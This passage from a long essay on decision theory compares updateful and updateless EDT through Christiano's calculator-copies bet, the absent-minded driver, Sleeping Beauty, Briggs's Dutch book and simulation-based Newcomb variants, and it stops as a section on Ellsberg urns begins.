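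In the urn example, the updateful and updateless rules had to agree partly because the agent made each observation at most once in each world. Here, thousands of copies may make the same observation in one world. If u(w, a) is what a single copy receives in world w for act a, and N · P(o | w) copies in that world observe o, then ranking by the prior gives

Σ_w P(w) · N · P(o | w) · u(w, a) = N · P(o) · Σ_w P(w | o) · u(w, a).

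The right-hand side is the posterior expected value of one copy's bet, multiplied by a positive number that does not depend on the act. In the example, that number is N/2, and half of −$9.01 is about −$4.50. Ranking by the posterior instead replaces P(w) with P(w | o) on the left-hand side. Since P(w | o) already contains the factor P(o | w), that factor appears twice.

An agent can therefore err by counting the evidence twice or by not counting it at all. The table shows the break-even odds for four agents that have seen "true".

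| Credence in X used in the calculation | Which bets does the agent count? | Break-even odds on X |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Those of all copies that see "true" | 9,801:1 |
| 50% | Those of all copies that see "true" | 99:1 |
| 99% | Only its own | 99:1 |
| 50% | Only its own | 1:1 |

A CDT agent can't cause the other copies to do anything, so it counts only its own bet and needs the updated credence. According to a comment on Christiano's post, the argument against updating applies to every non-causal theory, but CDT without commitments needs to update to behave sensibly in everyday cases. Cooper and colleagues build on a related earlier result, which shows that when the only dependence is through exact copies, a CDT agent that counts copies in forming its credences can follow the best ex ante policy.

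Double counting also depends on the calculators failing independently. If one fault affected all of them, all N copies would see the same display. The number of bettors would then be N whether or not X was true, and the posterior and the prior would both give odds of 99:1.

### Belief as an output

The agent could avoid the mistake by no longer counting its copies, but Christiano thinks this amounts to rejecting EDT, because an impartial agent whose decision is correlated with many others' has to care more about possibilities that contain more of them. The remaining option is to stop conditioning on observations. Christiano sees an excellent simple argument for EDT, but no good argument for conditioning the agent's beliefs on its observations before applying EDT.

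Christiano finds two main justifications for updating. One counts the observers across possible worlds who would have made the same observation. The other is the Dutch book argument, which shows that some beliefs would lead an agent to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. He thinks both support only conclusions about how to bet, or perhaps about what "you" should expect to see next. An impartial agent adding up everyone's winnings needs to know what to expect from a standpoint that belongs to no particular observer, and he thinks neither justification establishes that.

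If enough copies of the agent use the calculator, some will see "true" whether or not X is true, so the fact that some copy saw "true" isn't evidence for X. The agent learns only that it is one of the copies that saw "true". Another comment on the post points out that if an agent updates only by excluding worlds where nobody makes its observation, it will act updatelessly in any large and sufficiently random universe. Here, such an agent excludes nothing, uses 50% as its probability for X, and bets at 99:1.

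People often use "belief" for the odds at which someone would bet, so Christiano concludes that for an EDT agent "beliefs are the output of EDT rather than the input". The agent starts with 50%, counts the bettors in each case, and ends up with odds of 99:1. Someone watching it bet would say it had updated. Christiano considers updating, like causation, a useful description of what happens inside good decision-making. Principles such as simplicity can still constrain the prior. EDT then no longer leaves open whether to be updateless, because only one version of the theory is reasonable.

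### Defences of the larger bet

Several commenters think the agent should take the bet at $1,000 to $1. One of them argues that the decision also affects how many copies bet, and that EDT is right to include this effect. Suppose every copy bets on whatever its own calculator displays. Whether or not X is true, 0.99N copies win $1 and 0.01N lose $1,000, so nobody should bet. If only the copies that see "true" bet, 0.99N copies win and none lose when X is true, while 0.01N lose and none win when X is false. The commenter considers this a real improvement because a copy that bets when X is true can no longer lose.

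That describes the two cases accurately, but it doesn't determine how much weight each should get. If each gets 50%, the group still loses about $4.50 per copy. The comparison does show that the agent's break-even odds depend heavily on which copies it thinks its choice is correlated with. If it thinks its choice determines whether all N copies bet on their displays, the number of bettors is the same whether or not X is true, so its break-even odds are 99:1 even if it has updated.

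A commenter in a 2026 discussion offers an analogy in which you check whether X is true on a calculator that is 99% reliable. Someone clones you N times with probability 0.99 if the answer is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong. If you see "true", you learn that X is probably true and that you probably have many clones. The commenter thinks you should bet at 9,999:1 (the exact figure is 9,801:1) and that Christiano's case is no different. The bet looks like double counting only because 0.99 happens to appear twice.

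The two cases do differ when evaluated from the prior, however. In the cloning case, before you look, the probability that X is true and you see "true" is 0.5 × 0.99, and the expected number of clones is then 0.99N. If X is false and you see "true", the corresponding figures are 0.5 × 0.01 and 0.01N. The ex ante break-even odds are therefore also 9,801:1. The reading and the cloning are separate random events that both favour the bet, and an updateless agent counts each of them once. Christiano's case involves only the accuracy of the calculators. This difference determines whether the group makes or loses money, although the commenter insists that it should not matter, and it does not change the agent's posterior calculation after it has seen "true".

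Finnveden, in *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform*, calls such bets "dumb and surely-avoidable accounting errors". He adds that they arise in mundane situations, so an EDT agent can't dismiss them as unfair thought experiments. He also thinks they probably expose an updateful EDT agent to Dutch books that CDT avoids. The agent would then do worse than a CDT agent, and would also miss gains available to a more updateless agent.

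One reply to Finnveden enlarges the group of people whose choices are correlated. Throughout a large universe, agents like you are betting on other questions about which they began with no idea. If you take the larger bet on X, that is evidence that they take theirs. You have seen no calculator display for their questions, so you assess their bets from an ex ante position, from which they look bad. Suppose that K other groups, each of size N, face the same kind of bet about other statements. The updateful agent then breaks even when

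0.9801 + 0.495K = (0.0001 + 0.005K) · L.

With one other group, L is about 289, and the agent already refuses to risk $1,000. With ten other groups, L is about 118, and with a hundred, about 101. Finnveden grants that this may be right but finds it unsatisfying, since the agent bets sensibly only because other people's dilemmas happen to outweigh its own. It is still inclined to double count, and might do so if it faced a decision that was important and universal enough.

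Trial and error could also produce this inclination. A comment on Christiano's post describes identical copies of a learning program that play repeated rounds of the bet and are rewarded according to the group's total winnings. When X is true, 0.99N programs bet and each receives a reward of 0.99N. When X is false, 0.01N programs bet and each receives −10N. The rewards for betting, summed over the programs, are 0.98N² in the first case and −0.1N² in the second. Because most of the programs are not betting when the losses occur, they learn to bet even though the group loses money on average.

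Some defenders of the calculator bet blame EDT for the result in a stranger case. Finnveden describes an agent that cares only about how much it donates to a charity. It can donate $10, or spend the $10 on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. It considers a policy of buying the ticket and, if it wins, donating the prize and then making 1,000 copies of itself in its current state, in which it is still considering the policy. If the agent favours possibilities in proportion to how many copies of itself they contain, its credence that it will win under this policy is 10.01/11, or 91%. It therefore expects to donate $91, although the ticket is worth only $1. Finnveden regards this as nearly decisive against combining EDT with that way of updating. A commenter replied that the fault lies with EDT, because it tells agents to choose acts for the good news they bring, and that an agent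 following a theory such as FDT would not buy the ticket.

### Must betting odds equal credences?

The complaint that 99.99% is too high assumes that an agent's odds should match its credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that Dutch book arguments ordinarily assume this too, supposing that an agent with a given degree of belief in a proposition will accept bets at the corresponding odds.

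Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, describe a case where your betting odds shouldn't match your credence. Someone tosses a fair coin and offers you a bet that it landed heads. If it did, someone has secretly replaced all the money with perfect forgeries. Otherwise the money is real. You can't tell whether the money is real, so your credence in heads stays at 1/2. Yet you should refuse the bet at any odds, because you can lose real money but win only forgeries. Bradley and Leitgeb conclude that odds and credences may differ when the size of a bet depends on the outcome and the agent can't see how large the bet is.

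If X is true, 99 times as many copies hold the calculator bet. DiGiovanni therefore sees nothing wrong with an agent being 99% confident in X and betting as if X were 99.99% likely. If an agent's evidence makes one possibility more likely, and the agent also influences more people's decisions in that possibility, both facts should affect what it does.

The forgery case supports the general point that betting odds can differ from credences, but it doesn't support odds of 9,801:1. Refusing the bet in that case is also best ex ante, whereas copies who bet at up to 9,801:1 lose money on average on any bet at more than 99:1. The general point is just as useful to Christiano, whose agent uses a probability of 50% in its calculation but bets at 99% because the bet is larger if X is true.

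DiGiovanni has a stronger argument against letting such cases decide what to believe. Double counting occurs only if the agent follows a theory like EDT, cares about its copies' winnings, and regards their choices as correlated with its own. Suppose one of the copies becomes selfish overnight. It now counts only its own bet, so to keep betting at 99:1 it has to raise the credence in its calculation from 50% to 99%, although it has learned nothing about X. An agent unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct would presumably have to update by some intermediate amount. DiGiovanni finds this "bizarrely ad hoc" and can think of no other subject on which beliefs should depend on one's values in this way.

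Christiano admits that his argument assumes impartial values, and he treats some of the remaining cases as questions about what the agent cares about. In one of his examples, you are split into copies A and B, each with a button. If A presses, A loses $1 and B gains $2. If B presses, nothing happens. A copy that doesn't know which one it is will press. Once A sees a label identifying it as A, whether it should press depends on whether it still cares about B. On this view, A can learn which copy it is without changing its values, and becoming updateless is like agreeing in advance to keep caring about the other copy.

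DiGiovanni also argues that refusing to update can be bad ex ante. Ten people enter a room, and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, one random person gets a red jacket, and on tails, all ten do. Everyone with a jacket may take a bet that wins, say, $4 on heads and loses $1 on tails. An agent who sees that she has a jacket, keeps her credence in heads at 50%, and thinks only of her own money values the bet at 0.5 × $4 − 0.5 × $1 = $1.50. But before the toss, she had only a 5% chance of winning and a 50% chance of losing, so a policy of accepting was worth 0.05 × $4 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.30. Like the agent in the last row of the calculator table, she has not counted the evidence at all. If she instead ranked policies by the prior and included her chance of getting a jacket, she would refuse.

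A commenter argued that an agent can count its copies in its probabilities or in its utilities, but not in both, just as someone mixing purple paint can add the red before or after the blue, but won't get purple by adding it both times. DiGiovanni replied that updating and EDT aren't two attempts at the same task, and that he doesn't accept ex ante optimality as the aim of either.

In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), DiGiovanni adds that a strong intuition about what to choose is not a reason for choosing it. The essay doesn't discuss the calculator, but its argument applies to Christiano's remark that the answer is "clearly" 99%. That intuition does have a reason behind it, because the copies lose money on average if they all accept longer odds. DiGiovanni would let an agent act on this reason only if it could commit itself before looking at its calculator.

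### What a posterior is for

The disagreement is clearer if the copies state a probability instead of betting. Suppose every copy that sees "true" reports a probability q for X, receives the logarithmic score from the urn example, and wants to maximize the sum of all the copies' scores. The updateless agent ranks reports by the prior, so it reports 0.495/(0.495 + 0.005) = 99%. The updateful agent ranks them by the posterior, so it reports 0.9801/(0.9801 + 0.0001), or 99.99%, even though it believes the probability is 99%. The accurate figure is 99%, because over many statements, 99% of the copies that see "true" are looking at a true statement.

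DiGiovanni must therefore hold that a posterior represents how likely things are, and that neither the agent's bets nor even its forecasts need to reveal it. The posterior is still useful for making choices, but to choose well the agent must also consider how many others choose the same way. He must also accept that a group of agents who reason this way will predictably lose money if they haven't committed themselves beforehand.

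For Christiano, the posterior summarizes how an agent should bet and perhaps what it should expect to see, and the 50% in the calculation can't be the agent's opinion of X in the everyday sense. Rees similarly suggests in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* that, for agents who are unsure where in the world they are, betting odds play the role in rational action that philosophers usually assign to credences. Stuart Armstrong, in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011), likewise looks for the correct decision in such problems without calculating probabilities for who or where the agent is. DiGiovanni objects that Christiano accepts simplicity as a reason for adopting a prior but no comparable epistemic reason for updating it, and sees no principle that would allow the first and rule out the second.

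An agent could also agree with DiGiovanni about belief and with Christiano about betting. DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is surprised that people change their theory of belief to get the bets they want, when they could simply make those bets. The agent conditionalizes on the display and has 99% credence in X. To choose a bet, it weights the two cases by its prior, counts the copies in each, and also arrives at 99% odds. If every copy's calculator shared the same fault, or if the agent became selfish, its credence and its odds would both still be 99%.

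## The absent-minded driver and Sleeping Beauty: which beliefs fit the best plan

The calculator bet involved many copies of an agent who saw the same display. A single agent can also make the same observation twice, if it forgets the first time. Its beliefs about where it is may then depend on its own plan. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, give the example of a man in a bar planning his drive home. His home is off the second exit of the highway, and reaching it is worth 4. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

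He therefore has to follow the same rule at both exits. Always leaving the highway is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, but he does better if he randomizes. If he continues with probability p at every exit he reaches, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so his plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, so his best plan is to continue with probability 2/3. This gives him an expected payoff of 4/3.

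### What the driver believes at an exit

A driver with this plan always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two trips out of three. Over many trips, three fifths of the exits he reaches are first exits, so Piccione and Rubinstein give him a credence of 3/5 that he is at the first.

Suppose he assumes he will follow the plan at the other exit, whatever he does at this one. Leaving the highway is worth (3/5) · 0 + (2/5) · 4 = 8/5. If he continues from the first exit, he will get home one time in three and otherwise reach the motel, for an average of 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore also worth (3/5) · 2 + (2/5) · 1 = 8/5. Neither act is better, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

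In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry defend this way of reasoning at an exit. They conclude that planning and acting involve different considerations but are consistent with each other.

The driver's credences agree with the best plan because they weight each exit by how often he reaches it, and a small change in his probability of continuing affects what he does at every exit he reaches. If he continues with probability p, he reaches 1 + p exits on average, and his credence that he is at the first is 1/(1 + p). Leaving is then worth 4p/(1 + p), and continuing is worth (4 − 2p)/(1 + p). The value of continuing minus the value of leaving is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), which is the slope of V divided by the average number of exits he reaches. The slope is zero where V is highest, so under the best plan he is indifferent between leaving and continuing.

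### Where the paradox came from

Piccione and Rubinstein originally did a different calculation. They let the driver reconsider his plan for the rest of the trip, including any later exit, while he keeps his credence of 3/5. A new probability p is then worth

(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p),

which is greatest at p = 1/3. Changing to 1/3 seems to be worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping the plan. The driver has learned nothing he did not expect, and yet he now wants to continue half as often as he had decided in the bar.

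If he follows this advice, he follows it at the first exit too, and a driver who always continues with probability 1/3 gets only V(1/3) = 1. The calculation assumes that he will act differently from now on but followed the old plan at any exit he has already passed. Aumann and colleagues object that a driver can decide only what to do at the exit where he is, and that "whatever reasoning obtains at one must obtain also at the other". The original calculation would leave only one plan unchanged, which is to continue with probability 4/9, and that plan is worth about 1.19.

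Letting the credence vary along with p does not solve the problem. The expression becomes 2V(p)/(1 + p), which peaks at about p = 0.53. A commenter on Wei Dai's blog post, also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, explains that this counts the payoff from a trip past both exits twice, although the driver receives it only once. The driver's divisor, 1 + p, depends on his plan, so dividing by it can change how he ranks plans. Dividing by the probability of her observation would not change Ann's ranking of the options, because that probability did not depend on her answer.

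Piccione and Rubinstein replied to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). Most of the responses they discuss agree on exiting with probability 1/3, though for different reasons. Piccione and Rubinstein found Aumann and colleagues' assumptions plausible but not compelling. They asked why a driver who changes his mind now should not take this as evidence that he will do the same in identical circumstances later.

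They also described a driver who can change his later behaviour. At each exit, a program chooses for him. He can type Y to accept its choice, or N to replace it with a program that continues with some other fixed probability from then on. If the original program follows the best plan, the replacement continues with probability 1/3, and the driver assumes he typed Y at any earlier exit, then typing N is worth 1.8 and typing Y is worth 1.6.

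But this driver faces a new problem, which allows a better plan because a replacement program installed at one exit is still running at the next and so works as a partial memory. If the driver types N with probability q whenever the original program prompts him, the plan is worth (4 + q − 2q²)/3, which reaches its maximum of 1.375 at q = 1/4. He was therefore right to calculate at the exit that N was better than a plan of never typing it, but typing N every time would be a mistake, since that is worth only 1.

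### Beliefs that support a worse plan

When the driver can randomize, the best plan always passes the test of updated beliefs, but a worse plan may pass it too. Grove and Halpern, whom Piccione and Rubinstein quote, noticed that the driver values his trip at 4/3 in the bar and at more than that when he reaches an exit, even though he knew he would reach one. Suppose someone at each exit offers him 1.5 to give up the trip. If he plans to refuse, he refuses at the exit because the trip is worth 8/5 to him there, and he averages 4/3. If he plans to accept, he knows he is at the first exit. Accepting gets him 1.5, and he can't do better by driving on, since he would accept the same offer at the next exit. Both plans pass the test, but accepting is worth more.

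The test also requires the driver to be able to randomize. If he can't, his best plan is always to continue, which is worth 1. At an exit he then has a credence of 1/2 in each location, and leaving seems to be worth 2. But if he plans to leave, he knows he is at the first exit and would rather continue, so no plan passes the test. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox appears "in full strength" here, and deny that a rational agent must have access to a randomizing device.

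Dai asks why the driver shouldn't just remember the best plan, or work it out again, and follow it. An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) does this, with or without randomization, and turns down no good offers. But Dai writes that "epistemically it doesn't seem very satisfying", because UDT makes the right choice without using the probability of being at the first exit.

That probability can help with computation. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows that finding or even approximating the best plan can be very hard in large problems with a forgetful player. It instead studies plans that the player has no reason to change at any single decision point, given suitable beliefs about where she is. The best plan is always one of these. In other problems it is easier to leave the beliefs out. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) analyses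 a forgetful negotiator who doesn't know how long the bargaining has lasted, and shows that the equilibria are the same whether she acts on beliefs about the date or commits in advance to a probability of accepting.

### From the driver to Sleeping Beauty

In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) separate what to believe from what to do by considering a passenger who has no control over the car. The car leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits, which she can't tell apart. At the start, her credence that the car will pass both is 1/4. At an exit, her credence that it is the first is 2/3, so her credence that the car will pass both rises to (2/3)(1/4) + (1/3)(1/2) = 1/3. She was certain that she would reach an exit, so reaching one gives her no new information.

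Suppose she can buy a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. The ticket has an expected loss of $5 at the start but an expected gain of $3.33 at an exit. Buying at every exit is also the better plan, with an expected gain of $5, because she will hold two tickets whenever the car passes both exits. The plan and the updated credence agree again, but the plan would be just as good if she had no opinion about where she was.

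The philosopher Adam Elga made a similar problem well known in 2000. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be? Halfers say 1/2, because she knew she would wake and has learned nothing about the coin. Thirders say 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of the awakenings follow heads.

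The two answers come from different rules for treating "I observe this" as evidence about the world. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* distinguishes three such rules. For a given world, let n be the number of moments at which someone makes the observation, and N the total number of moments of experience.

- The **Self-Indication Assumption** (SIA) multiplies the prior probability of each world by n. There are twice as many awakenings after tails, so Beauty's credence in heads is 1/3.
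- The **Self-Sampling Assumption** (SSA) with the widest reference class multiplies it by n/N, the share of all moments that fit the observation. If the world contains nothing but Beauty's awakenings, the share is 1 in both cases and her credence stays at 1/2. If it also contains ten other moments, the shares are 1/11 and 2/12, and her credence falls to 6/17, or about 0.35.
- The **Self-Sampling Assumption with the narrowest reference class** only rules out worlds in which nobody makes the observation. Beauty wakes up in both cases, so her credence stays at 1/2.

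Piccione and Rubinstein had compared thirder and halfer beliefs in a problem with the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. The thirder rule is the one that gave the driver 3/5. They found the halfer rule reasonable too, but noted that it exposes an agent to "a sort of 'money pump'". Suppose each time Beauty wakes, she can take a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A halfer who considers each bet on its own accepts every time, so she wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half.

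### Briggs's pair of bets

A halfer can escape the money pump by taking into account that she will bet twice if the coin landed tails. A thirder who does the same gets into trouble, as Rachael Briggs showed in 2010. DiGiovanni restates the case with two bets, where ε is a very small sum:

- On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins 15 + 2ε on heads and loses 15 − ε on tails.
- At each awakening, she can take a bet that loses 20 − ε on heads and wins 5 + ε on tails.

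The Sunday bet has an expected value of 1.5ε, so she accepts it whatever she will believe later. The waking bet depends on her credence and on her decision theory. As with the calculator, she counts only the bet in front of her under CDT, but under EDT she counts both bets if the coin landed tails. A thirder who follows EDT calculates

(1/3)(−20 + ε) + (2/3) · 2 · (5 + ε) = 5ε/3,

and accepts. If the coin landed heads, she wins 15 and loses 20. If it landed tails, she loses 15 and wins 5 twice. She ends up about 5 poorer either way, which makes the pair of bets a Dutch book.

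A different pair of bets produces a sure loss for a halfer who follows CDT. On Sunday she can take a bet that loses 15 − ε on heads and wins 15 + ε on tails. At each awakening she can take a bet that wins 10 + ε on heads and loses 10 − ε on tails. She considers both slightly favourable, so she accepts them and again loses about 5 whichever way the coin landed. The table gives the value of a single decision to accept the waking bet, and includes ε only where it affects the decision.

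| Credence in heads | Decision theory | Waking bet in Briggs's pair | Waking bet in the other pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | CDT | −3.33 | −3.33 |
| 1/3 | EDT | slightly above 0 | −10 |
| 1/2 | CDT | −7.50 | slightly above 0 |
| 1/2 | EDT | −5 | −5 |

A CDT thirder and an EDT halfer both refuse the waking bet in both pairs, and they would agree on any other bet of this kind, because each counts tails double once, the thirder in her credence and the halfer in her winnings. An EDT thirder counts tails double in both her credence and her winnings, as in the calculator bet, so she bets at 4:1 on tails. A CDT halfer doesn't count tails double in either and bets at 1:1.

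### Who needs to worry about the loss

DiGiovanni thinks that the EDT thirder can answer Briggs. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, before she has anything to update on, she sees that the two bets together guarantee a loss and commits to taking only the Sunday bet. If she can't commit, she wakes up believing that tails is more likely than heads, and that two of her are betting if the coin landed tails. The waking bet is then favourable whether or not she took another bet on Sunday. Her choice is a mistake only when judged from her position before the toss, which she no longer occupies.

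The arithmetic supports DiGiovanni on one point. Judged from Sunday, the waking bet alone loses 20 on heads and wins 10 on tails, for an expected value of about −5. Adding the Sunday bet only replaces this expected loss with a certain one. Someone who accepts the ex ante standard can therefore reject the waking bet without the Dutch book, and the certainty of the loss gives little further reason to reject it to anyone who doesn't accept that standard.

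But Beauty is in the earlier position on Sunday, unlike an agent who first hears of counterfactual mugging after the toss. If she can't commit, she would pay almost 5 to stop the bookmaker from offering bets to her later selves. DiGiovanni accepts such conflicts. He cites Brian Hedden's defence of "time-slice rationality", the view that what is rational for a person at one time doesn't depend on being consistent with that person at other times.

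A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay thought this left the thirder in an odd position, because any agent that foresees such conflicts has a reason to make itself updateless. In the long run, nearly all agents would then have stopped updating on their own location, even though the thirder holds that updating is correct. DiGiovanni answered that those agents won't update because their earlier selves bound them not to, and that no earlier self had bound him.

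### Why the updateless agent's bets don't settle the question

An updateless Beauty ranks policies by her Sunday credences. Accepting the waking bet whenever she wakes up is worth

(1/2)(−20 + ε) + (1/2) · 2 · (5 + ε) = −5 + 1.5ε,

so she refuses. Her credence on waking does not appear in the calculation. She could be a halfer, a thirder or undecided, and she would make the same bets.

In counterfactual mugging, separate bets that no predictor took into account revealed the agent's posterior, but they don't work here. If Beauty can buy a $1 ticket on heads at every awakening, the policy of buying at price c is worth (1/2)(1 − c) − (1/2) · 2c, so she pays up to 33 cents. If the bookmaker honours only one ticket per experiment and refunds any other, she pays up to 50 cents. Both prices follow from the same prior and differ because of how many tickets count.

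Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* considers games in which the winnings from separate awakenings add up. A thirder who follows CDT always does as well as possible ex ante in these games, but a halfer who follows CDT sometimes does not. Conitzer doubts that this settles what Beauty should believe. An EDT agent would need the halfer's credence to achieve the same result, and an updateless agent would not need either credence.

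Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory does without these credences. The agent identifies every decision linked to its own, uses ordinary probabilities for the coin, and chooses as if it controlled all the linked decisions together. Its choice then depends on how it values the outcomes. Suppose that at each awakening Beauty can buy, for c dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about the total her awakened selves receive, she pays up to 67 cents, since (1/2)(−c) + (1/2) · 2(1 − c) is positive below that price. If she cares about their average, she pays up to 50 cents. Thirders and halfers would also pay up to 67 and 50 cents respectively, but they disagree about the probability of tails, while Armstrong's two Beauties both use 1/2.

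Judging credences by their accuracy raises the same difficulty. Suppose Beauty reports a probability q for heads at each awakening and receives the logarithmic score from the urn example. If the researchers add up her scores, she maximizes (1/2) log q + (1/2) · 2 log(1 − q), and q = 1/3 is best. If they average her scores within each experiment, q = 1/2 is best. We therefore cannot use accuracy to choose a credence until we decide whether being right twice in one experiment is better than being right once.

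DiGiovanni looks for an answer in epistemic principles. He splits the question "how likely was I to observe this, if the world is like that?" into how likely I was to exist and, if I did, which observer I was likely to be. He finds it plausible that "I" refers to a first-person perspective that was equally likely to be any observer's, which gives the factor n/N. If the agent was bound to exist in any suitable world, the result is the SSA with the widest reference class. If it was more likely to exist in worlds with more observers, we also multiply by N, which gives the SIA. Someone who thinks that "I" could only have been this particular observer will prefer the narrowest reference class. DiGiovanni leans slightly towards the widest but has some sympathy for the narrowest. None of these views involves betting, so an agent can adopt one without first choosing a decision theory. But they depend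 on what it could mean for a person to have been someone else, which many people will find at least as obscure as Beauty's credence.

Tests of coherence between credences may be more useful. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, points out that halfers disagree about how to extend their answer to other problems, and attacks one complete version of it. In the example, researchers toss two coins on Sunday. They wake Beauty on Monday and Tuesday regardless of the results, and show her one coin on the first day and the other on the second. She does not know which day it is. On Sunday, her credence that the coins match is 1/2. When she wakes and sees heads, the rule with the narrowest reference class excludes only the case where both coins landed tails. The coins match in one of the three remaining cases, so her credence falls to 1/3. It also falls to 1/3 if she sees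 tails.

Beauty therefore has a credence of 1/2 on Sunday even though she knows it will soon be 1/3, whatever she sees. The other two rules keep her credence at 1/2, because both give double weight to the case where she sees heads twice. This predictable change is a serious objection to the narrowest rule, and it would apply equally to an updateless Beauty who never acted on her credence. It doesn't show that 1/2 is wrong in the original problem, since the widest reference class can give that answer too.

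### Which pairings fit the best policy

Cooper and colleagues restate a theorem by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2022) that generalizes the driver's calculation. It applies when an agent can randomize and the only things that depend on its policy are exact copies of itself, including its own later selves. A policy is then acceptable under CDT with thirder credences if and only if the ex ante value does not slope upward in the direction of any act. The best policy always meets this condition, as Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997. A policy that is only locally best, like refusing 1.5 to give up the trip, may also meet it. In Conitzer's additive games, the ex ante value is linear in each probability, so any policy that meets the condition is the best overall.

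EDT instead reaches the best policy with the narrowest reference class. With that class, the driver's probabilities for the three destinations stay as they were in the bar, because he reaches an exit on every trip. His expected payoff at an exit is then V(p), so he continues with probability 2/3. The mismatched pairings deviate slightly from the best policy. A thirder who follows EDT continues with probability 0.53, and a halfer who follows CDT continues with probability 0.74.

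DiGiovanni notes that the result for EDT seems to rest on two assumptions: the agents who act as you do are exactly those in your epistemic situation, and you care about their payoffs as much as your own. The first assumption fails in the two-coin case. Suppose that at each awakening Beauty can take a bet that wins 2 if the coins differ and loses 3 if they match. The side she sees is irrelevant to the bet, so she expects to choose the same way on both days, whichever sides she sees. With a credence of 1/3 that the coins match, she values accepting at (2/3) · 4 − (1/3) · 6 = 2/3. On Sunday, the same policy was worth (1/2) · 4 − (1/2) · 6 = −1. If her choice were evidence only about awakenings where she saw the same side, she would count one bet when the coins differ and two when they match, and would rightly refuse.

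### Believing that you may be a simulation

Newcomb's problem has no forgetful agent, but its predictor, like Omega, might work by simulating the agent. In the standard version the large box is opaque, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT could recommend the ex ante best policy if the agent thought it might be the simulation. If the agent's credence that it is the simulation is 1/2, taking only the large box is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both, because taking only the large box in the simulation causes the predictor to fill it.

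An unreliable predictor turns Newcomb's problem into a version of Sleeping Beauty. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent with probability s and follows the result, and otherwise decides at random whether to fill the large box. The agent decides once if there is no simulation and twice if there is. Ex ante, taking only the large box is better whenever s is above 0.1%. A thirder has credence s/(1 + s) that she is the simulation, and CDT then gives her the same threshold. A halfer's credence is s/2, which gives a threshold of about 0.2%. If s is 0.15%, the halfer takes both boxes and gives up an average of $500.

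Other kinds of dependence need more elaborate simulations. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who decides twice without remembering the first time and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would behave this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea on each occasion and followed the majority with probability 5/6. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so a thirder's credence that she is a simulation is 6/7.

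With thirder beliefs, CDT endorses cooperating with probability 0.88, which is the best policy ex ante and worth about 2.19. It also endorses never cooperating, worth about 2.08, and cooperating with probability 0.36, worth about 1.68. The last is the worst policy available, but CDT endorses it because the slope of the expected value curve is zero at its minimum, just as it is at its maximum.

Cooper and colleagues extend the method to any case where the other party's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. Their most general rule, "Generalised Generalised Thirding", is defined without reference to simulations. It weights each place where the agent might be by how strongly the behaviour there responds to small changes in the policy. With these beliefs, CDT always endorses the best policy, though it may endorse others too.

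The result holds only if the parties randomize independently each time they act and the dependence contains no jumps, such as a predictor reacting to whether p is above an exact threshold. Cooper and colleagues prove that with jumps allowed, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief always makes the best policy acceptable to CDT. A theory is "reasonable" in their sense if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, expects its act to influence what that copy does, and gives no credence to situations that cannot arise. They also judge policies by what those policies indicate, as EDT does, whereas a CDT agent planning its policy at any time after birth would still choose to take both boxes if the predictor had relied on its genes.

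The beliefs that fit the best policy are not unique either. If a predictor's behaviour fits a model with three simulations, it also fits one with four, in which the predictor ignores one of the results. Dorothea's credence that she is a simulation would then be 8/9 instead of 6/7, and CDT would endorse the same policies. She can't work out which credence is right from a good policy alone, and would need to know how Theodora actually reaches her decisions.

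Some beliefs that would justify the best policy conflict with what the agent can see. Cooper and colleagues mention a prisoner's dilemma between twins who wear shoes of different colours. If Dorothea's shoes are red and Theodora's are blue, Dorothea can look down and rule out being Theodora. CDT would recommend cooperating only if she gave some credence to being Theodora, or a simulation that determines what Theodora does. An updateless EDT agent in her place cooperates because that is the best policy under the prior, and she can remain certain that her shoes are red.

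## An Ellsberg urn with a partial report: belief states that carry more than a posterior

Most of the conflicts between a plan and a posterior discussed so far have involved a predictor, copies of the agent or a lapse of memory. An agent with no single prior can face the same conflict without any of these.

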